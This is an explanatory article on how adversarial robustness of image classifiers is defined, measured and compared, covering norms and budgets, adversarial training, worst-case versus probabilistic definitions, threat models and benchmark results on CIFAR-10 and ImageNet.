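# How adversarial robustness is defined, measured and weighed in image classifiers

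## Image classifiers, adversarial examples and the properties that make a classifier reliable

Adversarial robustness is the ability of an image classifier to keep giving the right answer when someone alters an image to cause an error. An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. Such a network can label almost every photograph in a test correctly and still fail on a copy of one that has been altered too slightly for a person to notice. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, named autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection as uses in which such failures become a security problem.

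### From pixels to a label

An image classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers. Each pixel contributes three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the strength of red, green and blue, which programmers usually rescale to lie between 0 and 1. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels is thus a list of 3,072 numbers. The network processes these numbers layer by layer to produce one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the label. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) write the classifier as a function $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$, with $d$ input numbers and $C$ classes, in *RobustBench*, which describes a public benchmark of robust classifiers.

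The scores can take any value, so a last step, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If a network with three classes gives "cat" a score of 2, "dog" 1 and "frog" 0, the softmax yields 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these probabilities is the classifier's confidence in its label. It can be low, because it only has to be higher than the probability of each other class. In *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models* (2023), GoogLeNet, a network from Google, correctly labels a photograph as "tiger shark" with a confidence of only 0.3484.

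To set the weights, the training program computes a loss for each labelled picture, a number that grows as the probability assigned to the correct class shrinks. It then computes the gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to raise the loss, and moves all the weights slightly the opposite way. The program can also keep the weights fixed and compute the gradient for the pixels. Many attacks on classifiers start with this gradient, which gives the direction to change each pixel value to raise the loss.

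Much of the research on robustness uses two collections of labelled photographs. *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, by Krizhevsky, describes the smaller one, CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 6,000 for each of ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Classifiers are trained on 50,000 of these images. The other 10,000, exactly 1,000 per class, form the test set, which is used only after training.

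ImageNet is much larger. It became the common benchmark through a yearly contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) recount the contest's history in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The usual version has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes, and *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) gives "sea snake", "sandwich", "vase" and "leopard" as examples. Researchers generally test on a separate validation set of 50,000 images, as in *Exploring the Vision Processing Unit as Co-processor for Inference* (2018). The images are also bigger, and at 256 by 256 pixels, one image is a list of 196,608 numbers, any of which an attacker can change.

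### The discovery of adversarial examples

People attacked classifiers before neural networks dominated the field. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and others noted that spammers could get past simple spam filters by adding "good words" to their messages, and by 2013 Battista Biggio and others had demonstrated attacks that followed a model's gradient. For photographs, though, it seemed safe to assume that a tiny change would not change a classifier's label, since the photograph would still show the same object.

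In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested that assumption. They took an image $x$ that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network give that label to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel value within its valid range. Because the smallest change is hard to compute exactly for a large network, they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine that penalised both the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label, adjusting the balance between the two until the label flipped. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that worked and was hard to see. They named the altered images "adversarial examples". In one set, AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on ImageNet, labels each original correctly and each altered copy "ostrich".

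Random noise lowers a classifier's accuracy far less than adversarial changes do. Szegedy and colleagues added noise to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, until a person could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes with about a sixteenth of the noise's standard deviation reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, even ones trained on different images. Images that fooled one digit classifier fooled another in 2% to 87.1% of cases, depending on the pair.

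The standard illustration came a year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet correctly labels a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. The researchers computed whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss, then moved every value by 0.007 in that direction. The altered picture looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labels it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. When given only the pattern of changes, GoogLeNet labels it "nematode" rather than "gibbon", with 8.2% confidence.

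Goodfellow and colleagues also argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear, whereas earlier guesses had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves each of $n$ values by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. If $m$ is 0.01, a figure chosen only for illustration, then with 196,608 input values and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 the total moves by about 13.8. When that total is a class score, the odds between this class and any other change by a factor of almost a million. Random noise of the same size typically shifts the total by only about 0.03, because it pushes some products up and others down, and these changes mostly cancel.

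The arithmetic is exact for a linear model but only suggestive for a deep network. The evidence that it carries over is indirect. The panda attack, called the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step computed as if the network were linear, and it reliably fooled a wide variety of models.

The panda example also assumes that the attacker can feed numbers straight into the network. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* gives the size of the change as that of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image, and *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that a standard 8-bit PNG file cannot store it. An attacker who can feed in numbers directly needs little skill. For a demonstration in *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023), the only significant edit to a stock MATLAB script was a new target class, and SqueezeNet, a small ImageNet network, then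 labelled a golden retriever "cabbage butterfly".

### How to measure the size of a change

Szegedy and colleagues measured the size of a change with the L2 norm, while Goodfellow and colleagues used the L-infinity norm. The literature was also using the L0 norm by the time *Towards Evaluating the Robustness* (2016) presented stronger attacks, one for each of the three norms.

All three take the list of changes to the pixel values and reduce it to one number. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so a limit on it lets the attacker touch the whole image, but only lightly. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 limit the attacker can spend the allowance in one spot or spread it thin. The L0 norm counts the values that changed and ignores by how much, which leaves the attacker free to repaint a few points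 completely. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm in the mathematical sense, but the name has stuck.)

The norm determines which of two changes to an image is larger. The table compares two changes to a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Change to the image | L-infinity | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| One value goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

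The second change is smaller than the first under L2 and L0, but 32 times as large under L-infinity. The largest change an attacker may make is called the perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, and it is meaningful only when the norm is specified. None of these norms closely matches human perception. Shifting a detailed photograph one pixel to the left can be a large change under all three, even though the photograph looks the same to a person.

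### Adversarial training

The discovery suggested a remedy: put adversarial examples into the training data. Szegedy and colleagues tried this on digits, with a pool of altered examples that they kept renewing, but their search was too slow for wide use. The one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues made the altered images cheap, and they trained on a loss that gave altered and unaltered images equal weight. Mądry and colleagues then wrote the idea as a single problem:

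$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ an image, $y$ its correct label and $L$ the loss. $S$ is the set of allowed changes, such as all those with an L-infinity norm of at most $\varepsilon$. The inner part finds the change $\delta$ in $S$ that raises the loss most while the weights are fixed. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses.

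The two parts alternate on one small batch of images after another. The training program usually starts from a random change within the budget and takes several small steps along the gradient, each of which raises the loss. After each step, it brings any pixel value outside the budget back within it. It then updates the weights using the altered images instead of the originals. This changes the network slightly, so the next batch needs adversarial examples computed with the new weights. With ten steps to alter the images, each weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training.

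If the loss stayed low under the true worst change, no allowed change could fool the network. But the inner search may miss that change, so a low training loss does not prove that the network is robust. The method also does not directly train against changes outside $S$, so experiments are needed to tell whether the protection extends to an attacker who uses a different norm or a larger budget. A model without this kind of training is called a standard model and is the usual point of comparison.

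### The properties that robustness competes with

Adversarial training changes a classifier's weights, so it can also affect properties other than robustness. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 326 ImageNet classifiers on nine properties because researchers had mostly studied such properties one at a time. Several of the nine matter when judging robustness.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it labels correctly under every change within the attacker's budget. Calibration is how closely the classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 80% of the labels it gives at 80% confidence are correct.

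Corruption robustness is accuracy under ordinary image damage such as noise, blur or compression. The test result is an average over kinds and strengths of damage, because nobody chooses the damage to fool the classifier, whereas robust accuracy depends on the worst case for each image. Accuracy under distribution shift is accuracy on images that differ from the training data for reasons other than an attack, such as sketches given to a classifier trained on photographs. Evenness across classes, which Hesse and colleagues call class balance, is the degree to which the classifier performs equally well on all classes.

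Hesse and colleagues divide a classifier's accuracy on attacked, corrupted or shifted images by its accuracy on clean images. They call this ratio relative robustness, and it shows how much of its clean accuracy the classifier keeps. They warn that each of their tests is only a proxy for the property it is meant to measure, and that other tests may lead to different conclusions.

A classifier with high clean accuracy can still be unreliable in other ways. Suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 95%. Of its 500 errors, 300 are on the 1,000 cat images, so its accuracy is 70% on cats and nearly 98% on everything else. Its average confidence is 99%, four percentage points above its accuracy. It still labels 8,500 of the test images correctly after a moderate blur, but only 5,000 of 10,000 drawings of the same ten classes. When an attacker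 can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, it labels none of the test images correctly.

Some methods, though not adversarial training, can also improve one property without changing others. Dividing all of this classifier's scores by 2 before the softmax lowers its confidence on every image but changes no labels, because the order of the scores stays the same. In the earlier example with three classes, the probability of "cat" drops from 0.67 to 0.51, and "cat" remains the answer. The division may improve calibration a good deal, while clean accuracy and robust accuracy stay the same.

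### The order of an evaluation

An evaluator first chooses a definition, since "robust" can refer to several different quantities. The evaluator then writes down a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change, so that there is something definite to measure. To measure robustness, the evaluator runs attacks and counts the images that the model still classifies correctly. An attack that finds no adversarial example has not shown that none exists, so the resulting robust accuracy is an upper bound, and the evaluator has to check whether a better attack would lower it. Once the score has held up, the evaluator compares the robust model with a standard one on clean accuracy, calibration, corrupted and shifted images, and the separate classes. The last step is to weigh these results for the application, since a program that sorts holiday photographs may never be attacked,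 while a face-recognition gate probably will be.

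## Choosing a definition of adversarial robustness

An evaluator decides whether an attack has succeeded by comparing the classifier's label with a reference label. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) sorts the literature into three definitions, which differ in the reference label they use. Let $h(x)$ be the label that a classifier gives to an image $x$, $c(x)$ the true label, and $x'$ an altered copy of $x$ within the perturbation budget.

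- Prediction change: $h(x') \neq h(x)$. The attack succeeds if the classifier's label differs from the one it gave to the original image, whether or not that label was right.
- Corrupted instance: $h(x') \neq c(x)$. The attack succeeds if the classifier's label differs from the true label of the original image.
- Error region: $h(x') \neq c(x')$. The attack succeeds if the classifier's label differs from the true label of the altered image.

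The risk under each definition is the share of images for which at least one allowed $x'$ succeeds. For error region, with a budget of $\varepsilon$, it is

$$\mathrm{Risk}_\varepsilon(h,c)=\Pr_{x}\big[\exists\, x' :\ \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ and }\ h(x')\neq c(x')\big]$$

The original image is an allowed $x'$, since a change of size zero fits any budget. An image that the classifier already mislabels therefore counts as a failure under the corrupted instance and error region definitions, but under prediction change it counts as one only if the attacker can change the predicted label.

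### An example with ten images

Suppose a classifier labels eight of ten test images correctly and mislabels the other two. An attacker can change the classifier's answer on one of the two mislabeled images. On three of the eight correctly labeled images, the attacker can make the classifier answer wrongly without changing what the image shows. The attacker can also alter one of the remaining five so that its true label changes but the classifier's answer stays the same.

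| Images | Number | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong at the start, answer can change | 1 | failure | failure | failure |
| Wrong at the start, answer cannot change | 1 | | failure | failure |
| Right at the start, answer can become wrong | 3 | failure | failure | failure |
| Right at the start, true label can change but answer stays | 1 | | | failure |
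| Right at the start, attacker can do nothing | 4 | | | |
| Risk | 10 | 40% | 50% | 60% |

Robust accuracy normally follows the corrupted-instance definition, so here it is 50%. Clean accuracy is 80%, which makes relative robustness 50/80, or 62.5%.

The three risks agree when the classifier labels every original image correctly and no allowed change alters a true label. If the evaluator drops the two mislabelled images and the attacker can no longer change any true label, each definition gives three failures in eight. The condition on true labels alone makes corrupted instance and error region agree. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, count image classification among the natural settings where the definitions coincide, because the altered image still looks like the original to a person. That is plausible for a small budget but less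 so for a large one, so experiments on whether true labels change matter when an evaluator sets the budget.

Outside images, the definitions can give very different results. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that read a string of random bits and answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1. Suppose the correct rule checks 5 bits, while a learned rule checks the same 5 and 95 others. By their formula for prediction change, an attacker must flip 50 bits on average to change the learned rule's answer. Under the error-region definition, two or three flips usually suffice, because setting the 5 relevant bits to 1 makes "yes" the correct answer while the learned rule still answers "no". The learned rule is therefore very robust by the prediction-change definition, even though its answer stays the same when the correct answer changes.

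### Which definition an evaluator can use

Diochnos and colleagues recommend the error-region definition as the default, because it is the only one of the three that guarantees the classifier mislabels the altered input. It suits theorems, where the true label is a known function of the input. For example, they proved that if the inputs are random strings of 10,000 bits, an attacker can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50% by flipping about 117 bits per string. They note that the proof does not cover the distributions that produce real images.

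The error-region definition is rarely practical for photographs because nobody has labels for the altered images, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) explain in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*. An attack program may try thousands of versions of one picture, and a person would have to judge each of them. Wang and colleagues therefore use the corrupted-instance definition, which needs only the labels that come with the test set.

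Prediction change needs no labels, but it assigns zero risk to a classifier that gives every image the same label. Corrupted instance, by contrast, can penalise a perfect classifier. If an attacker alters an image of a 3 so much that it becomes an 8, the correct answer "8" counts as an error.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that many papers count an altered image as an adversarial example only if the classifier labelled the original correctly, while others accept any change of label. In the ten-image example, dropping the requirement raises the number of adversarial examples from three to four.

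### A fixed budget or the smallest change

Robust accuracy fixes the budget and counts images. An evaluator can also do the reverse, and find for each image the smallest change that causes an error. Carlini and colleagues give both quantities as averages over images $x$ with true labels $y$, where $D$ is the size of the change and $L$ the loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L(h(x'),y)\Big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{x':\,h(x')\neq y} D(x,x')\Big]$$

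If $L$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the left-hand quantity is one minus robust accuracy. The right-hand quantity is the average size of the smallest change, though some researchers report the median instead. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) uses the prediction-change form of the average, which counts the smallest change that flips the classifier's own label.

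Robust accuracy and the smallest change that causes an error can rank classifiers differently. For example, two classifiers could be tested on the same five images, with changes measured by the L-infinity norm in units of 1/255. The smallest changes that cause errors are 1, 1, 9, 9 and 9 for classifier A, and 7 on every image for classifier B. At a budget of 8, robust accuracy is 60% for A and 0% for B. At a budget of 6, it is 60% for A and 100% for B. The average smallest change is 5.8 for A and 7 for B, but the median is 9 for A and 7 for B.

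A fixed budget makes sense when the evaluator can justify a particular limit on the attacker. Otherwise, the smallest change to each image that causes a misclassification is more informative. A robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against the budget, shows these smallest changes for all images at once. An attack program can only approximate them, just as it can only estimate robust accuracy.

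### Natural error and boundary error

A robust accuracy of 50% can come from two different faults. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate them for a classifier with two classes:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is one minus robust accuracy, and the natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$ is one minus clean accuracy. The boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of original images that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. In the ten-image example, the natural error is 20% and the boundary error is 30%, so robust accuracy is 50%. A classifier with 45% natural error and 5% boundary error would have the same robust accuracy, but most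 of its robust error would come from mislabeling the original images. The training method in the same paper, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error and a setting for their relative weight.

The paper also contains a toy problem in which the perfect classifier has a higher robust error than a useless one. The inputs are points on a line from 0 to 1, divided into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ that alternate between negative and positive. The perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within $\varepsilon$ of the next stripe, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural error of 50% and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%.

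The result reverses under the error-region definition. The perfect classifier has a risk of zero, because its answer is still right after the point has moved. The constant classifier has a risk of 100%, because an attacker can move any point in a positive stripe into a negative one. The problem is extreme by design, since the attacker can always change the true label, but it shows that corrupted-instance scores are trustworthy only while the budget is too small to change that label.

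### Probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness replaces the worst change to an image with a random one. It is the chance that the classifier answers correctly after such a change:

$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta\sim p(\cdot\mid x)}\big[h(x+\delta)=c(x)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the distribution of the changes, which the evaluator has to choose. A common choice is to change every pixel value by its own random amount between $-0.03$ and $0.03$. The classifier's score is the average of $\mathrm{PR}(x)$ over the test images.

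Versions of this metric also differ in which label they compare with the new one. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier version, from 2019, used the classifier's original label. They switched to the true label because a network that always gives the same wrong answer would otherwise get a perfect score. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) also uses the original label, defining robustness as the chance that the prediction stays the same.

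The exact probability is an integral over every possible change, which Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, call generally intractable. Sampling gives an estimate. The evaluator draws $m$ random changes $\delta_1,\dots,\delta_m$ and takes the share of correct answers:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PR}}(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[h(x+\delta_j)=c(x)\big]$$

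If the true value is $q$, the typical error of an estimate from $m$ draws is $\sqrt{q(1-q)/m}$. With $q=0.98$ and 1,000 draws, that is about 0.4 percentage points. Wang and colleagues found that one draw per image is often enough to estimate the average over a large test set, because the errors on single images cancel. With 10,000 images and an average of 90%, the typical error is at most 0.3 percentage points. Sampling works badly for a single image on which failures are very rare, so such cases need methods designed for estimating rare events.

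*Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) adds a threshold $\rho$. An image passes if at most a share $\rho$ of the random changes cause an error, so $\rho=0.01$ allows errors on up to 1% of them. As $\rho$ shrinks, the requirement gets closer to the worst case. A high average accuracy can hide images that fail this test. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 models, tested a standard model on the CIFAR-10 images that it labels correctly, with random changes of up to 0.03. The model's average accuracy under these changes was 97.64%, but only 89.82% of the images passed with $\rho=0.01$.

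### The case for each kind of definition

That standard model also shows that a probabilistic score is a poor guide to performance under attack. Its robust accuracy was 0.0% under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks commonly used to test robust accuracy. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (2018) gives bounds on the gap between robustness to random noise and robustness to worst-case changes. Classifiers withstand random noise that is larger than the worst-case change by a factor typically on the order of the square root of the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the square root is about 55.

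The main reason to use a worst-case definition is that an attacker can search for a harmful change, however unlikely that change is to occur by chance. Carlini and colleagues also see a use for one where there is no attacker. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in a billion cases, whereas a deliberate search may find it. A classifier that meets a worst-case definition also withstands every kind of random noise within the budget, so the evaluator does not need to know which kind will occur.

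Advocates of probabilistic definitions focus on applications in which no attacker chooses the change to the image. Robey and colleagues consider worst-case training too conservative for these applications because it lowers accuracy on clean images to guard against changes that make up a tiny part of the allowed range. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, likewise calls the probabilistic view more practical. A probabilistic definition also lets the method in *PROVEN* (2018) certify considerably larger changes than a worst-case analysis does, with a guarantee of 99.99% instead of certainty.

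Wang and colleagues illustrate the point with a network that diagnoses disease from scans, where the equipment adds random noise. One network resists every allowed change on 80% of the scans, but noise often fools it on the other 20%. A second network is right under 95% of random changes overall, but resists every allowed change on far fewer scans. If noise fools the first network half the time on that other 20%, the network is right about 90% of the time overall, and the hospital should prefer the second. The first would still get the higher worst-case score, because an image counts as a failure whether the network gets it wrong on one noise draw in a billion or on half of them.

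But a probabilistic score depends on the distribution from which the changes are drawn. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues tested the standard model with three kinds of noise at a nominal size of 0.12. It kept 47.07% of its correct answers under uniform noise, 30.6% under Gaussian noise and 29.79% under Laplace noise. An adversarially trained model varied much less, from 94.85% to 91.29%. Wang and colleagues argue that the distribution need not match the noise a model encounters in use, as long as it gives some probability to every change of concern. This condition is hard to meet for images, because noise applied to each pixel separately will almost never produce a blur or a shadow.

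The choice of definition therefore depends on whether someone will deliberately search for a change that fools the classifier. A probabilistic score of 97.64% does not show that a classifier can withstand an attacker, as the AutoAttack result demonstrates. If the concern is sensor noise, a robust accuracy of zero is weak evidence that the classifier will fail often, so the evaluator should estimate the failure rate directly, using the noise that the sensor produces.

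### Relative and absolute scores

Any of these scores can be a share of all test images (an absolute score) or of only those that the classifier labels correctly before any alteration (a relative score). Dividing the absolute score by clean accuracy gives the relative one, and this can change a ranking. The table compares three variants of adversarial training from PRBench, all of which penalise differences between a network's outputs for the original and the altered image. All three train a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer design, on CIFAR-10.

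| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 81.47% | 49.05% | 60.2% |
| TRADES | 83.34% | 48.99% | 58.8% |
| ALP | 73.98% | 48.41% | 65.4% |

Of the three models, ALP has the highest relative robustness but the lowest robust accuracy. Its ratio is high because its clean accuracy is also the lowest, so neither accuracy measure gives a reason to choose it. The constant classifier on the striped line is an extreme case, with a relative robustness of 100%. Relative robustness helps researchers study robustness separately from accuracy, but someone choosing a model needs to know its robust accuracy.

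The same choice explains much of an apparent disagreement about probabilistic robustness. PRBench reports that adversarial training generally beats methods designed for random changes, while Wang and colleagues found that training on random noise did better. PRBench leaves out images that the model mislabels before any change is made, whereas Wang and colleagues count all images. Multiplying the PRBench scores by clean accuracy makes them roughly comparable to Wang and colleagues' scores.

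| Training method (PRBench, random changes up to 0.03) | Clean accuracy | Correct answers kept | Share of all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% |

Adversarial training drops from first place to last. Wang and colleagues tested changes of about the same size, and the noise-trained network scored 92.4%, the standard one 89.4% and the adversarially trained one 88.1%. Both studies also found that adversarial training can beat noise training when the changes are larger. At a size of 0.12 in PRBench, adversarial training leads on the share of all images too, with 79.5% against 66.4% for noise training. When Wang and colleagues roughly tripled the size of the changes, the adversarially trained network scored 86.1% and the network trained on the weaker noise scored 76.0%, but a network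 trained on the stronger noise scored 89.9%.

Zhang and colleagues defend PRBench's omission of images that the classifier gets wrong before any perturbation by arguing that a stable wrong answer is not a form of robustness. That is a good reason not to count these images as successes, but it doesn't justify leaving them out of the total, since a user who submits one will still get the wrong label.

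## Specifying the attacker: goals, knowledge and allowed changes

Every definition of robustness refers to changes that the attacker may make, so a robustness score means little until the evaluator specifies the threat model, which consists of the attacker's goals, knowledge and allowed changes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition of the AI 100-2 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines most of the vocabulary. It distinguishes evasion attacks, which alter an input to a trained classifier, from poisoning attacks, which tamper with the training data or the model itself. Adversarial robustness concerns only evasion, so a classifier with high robust accuracy may still be easy to poison.

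### What the attacker wants

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, as Szegedy and colleagues did with "ostrich". Vassilev and colleagues describe printed eyeglass frames that can be used for either type of attack on a face-recognition system, letting the wearer escape recognition or pass for a particular other person.

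Every successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one, so untargeted attacks are harder to resist. Robust accuracy measures resistance to untargeted attacks. On ImageNet, this can make a classifier seem less suitable for its application than it is, because an attack that changes the prediction from one breed of terrier to another counts as a full failure. If only certain errors do harm, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the evaluator can also report how often an attacker causes those errors.

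### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its weights, its training data and any defence added to it. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the answers. Vassilev and colleagues use "gray-box" for any attacker in between, such as one who knows the network's architecture but not its weights.

Black-box attacks depend on what the model returns for each query. If it returns confidence scores, the attacker can make small changes to an image and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker has to search for the point at which the label changes. Both methods take many queries, but Vassilev and colleagues report that recent ones typically need fewer than 1,000. If a service limits the number of queries, the threat model should include that limit.

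An attacker who cannot query the target can train a substitute network, attack it with full knowledge and send the resulting images to the target. How well the attack transfers depends on how similar the two networks are. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that detect AI-generated images, tested adversarial images made against each of seven detectors on the other six, with large L-infinity budgets of 16/255 and 32/255. The attacks transferred mainly between detectors with related architectures. Among detectors built on CLIP, a public network trained to match images with captions, even the least successful transfer fooled the target 77.6% of the time. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection for a classifier built on a public network.

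Most robustness research, including RobustBench by Croce and colleagues, assumes a white-box attacker. A white-box attacker can do anything a less informed attacker can, so a classifier that withstands every allowed change from the first also withstands every allowed change from the second. But Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumptions very strong and consider black-box attacks the most practical, so a low white-box score may overstate the danger to a classifier that outsiders can barely query.

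### Standard budgets and how to convert them

For CIFAR-10, RobustBench uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255 (eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255) and an L2 budget of 0.5. For ImageNet, it uses an L-infinity budget of 4/255.

These numbers are conventions. Mądry and colleagues had already used 8/255 for CIFAR-10 in 2017, and Croce and colleagues took their budgets from earlier work. The reasoning is that the original label should still be correct for any image within the budget, but this needs to be tested on people.

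The L-infinity and L2 budgets for CIFAR-10 are far from equivalent. If an attacker changes each of $d$ values by $\varepsilon$, the sum of the squared changes is $d\varepsilon^2$, so the L2 length is

$$\|\delta\|_2=\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$$

For 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, this comes to about 1.74, or nearly three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. The next table gives the largest change that each standard budget allows under both norms, assuming ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels.

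| Budget | Number of values | Largest change to one value | Largest L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 3,072 | 127.5/255 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

The L2 and L-infinity budgets each allow changes that the other forbids, so a score under one cannot be converted into a score under the other. Spread evenly over the image, an L2 length of 0.5 moves each value by only 2.3/255, less than the L-infinity budget permits. Concentrated in a single value, it moves that value halfway from black to white, 16 times as far as the L-infinity budget permits. Image size also matters. The ImageNet budget per value is half the CIFAR-10 budget, but it allows an L2 length three and a half times as large because the images have 49 times as many values.

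Researchers who test several norms together must choose which budgets to pair. *S2O* (2026), an adversarial training paper, tests networks on CIFAR-10 with two sets of budgets, one pairing 8/255 with an L2 budget of 1.5 and the other pairing 2/255 with 0.5. By the formula above, 8/255 corresponds to 1.74 and 2/255 to 0.43, so the budgets in each pair allow changes of roughly equal length, unlike the standard pair of 8/255 and 0.5. Both sets also include a budget of 12 in the L1 norm, the sum of the sizes of all the changes. This is far below the total of 96 from changing every value by 8/255, but it lets the attacker switch 12 values completely from 0 to 1.

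### Patches, physical objects, rotations and colours

A norm budget suits an attacker who submits image files and can set every pixel. Someone who puts a sticker in front of a camera can repaint one region at will but cannot change the rest, so the natural limit on such a patch is its area. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers 75 values. If the attacker turns them all from black to white, the change has an L2 length of 8.7, about 17 times the standard budget, although most of the picture is unchanged.

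A change to a physical object must also keep working as the distance, angle, lighting and camera vary. Vassilev and colleagues describe black and white stickers that fooled a road sign classifier under a range of such conditions. An attacker can simulate many views of an object and look for a design that works across them. The attacker also rarely knows in advance which photograph the camera will take. For digital images, an attacker can handle the same problem with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that causes errors when added to most images.

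A person can still easily recognise an object after the image is rotated by a few degrees, but the rotation can change most of the pixel values by more than any standard budget allows, so the evaluator has to limit the angle instead. The same goes for a shift in hue. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of robustness to many attacks, treats such whole-image changes as weaker than attacks that choose a separate small movement or colour shift for each pixel. Rotating the whole image gives the attacker one number to choose, rather than the thousands involved in moving each pixel separately.

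### Checking that a budget leaves the true label intact

One way to check whether the budget $\varepsilon$ is too large needs no human judges. If two test images with different labels are less than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the image halfway between them is within $\varepsilon$ of both, so the attacker may change either one into it. Whatever label a classifier gives that halfway image, it fails on at least one of the originals, so the budget is too large for that pair. But this check only finds conflicts between images in the test set, and an attacker can also turn an image into something that is not in the test set.

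Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for such drawings in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They used the handwritten digits of MNIST because it was the only dataset on which researchers had trained networks to resist large changes. For each of 100 test digits, their program slightly rotated and shifted digits of other classes and picked the one closest to the original. It then altered the original towards this digit within the budget. One member of the team also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new one.

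| L-infinity budget (pixel values from 0 to 1) | Label changed, automated | Label changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

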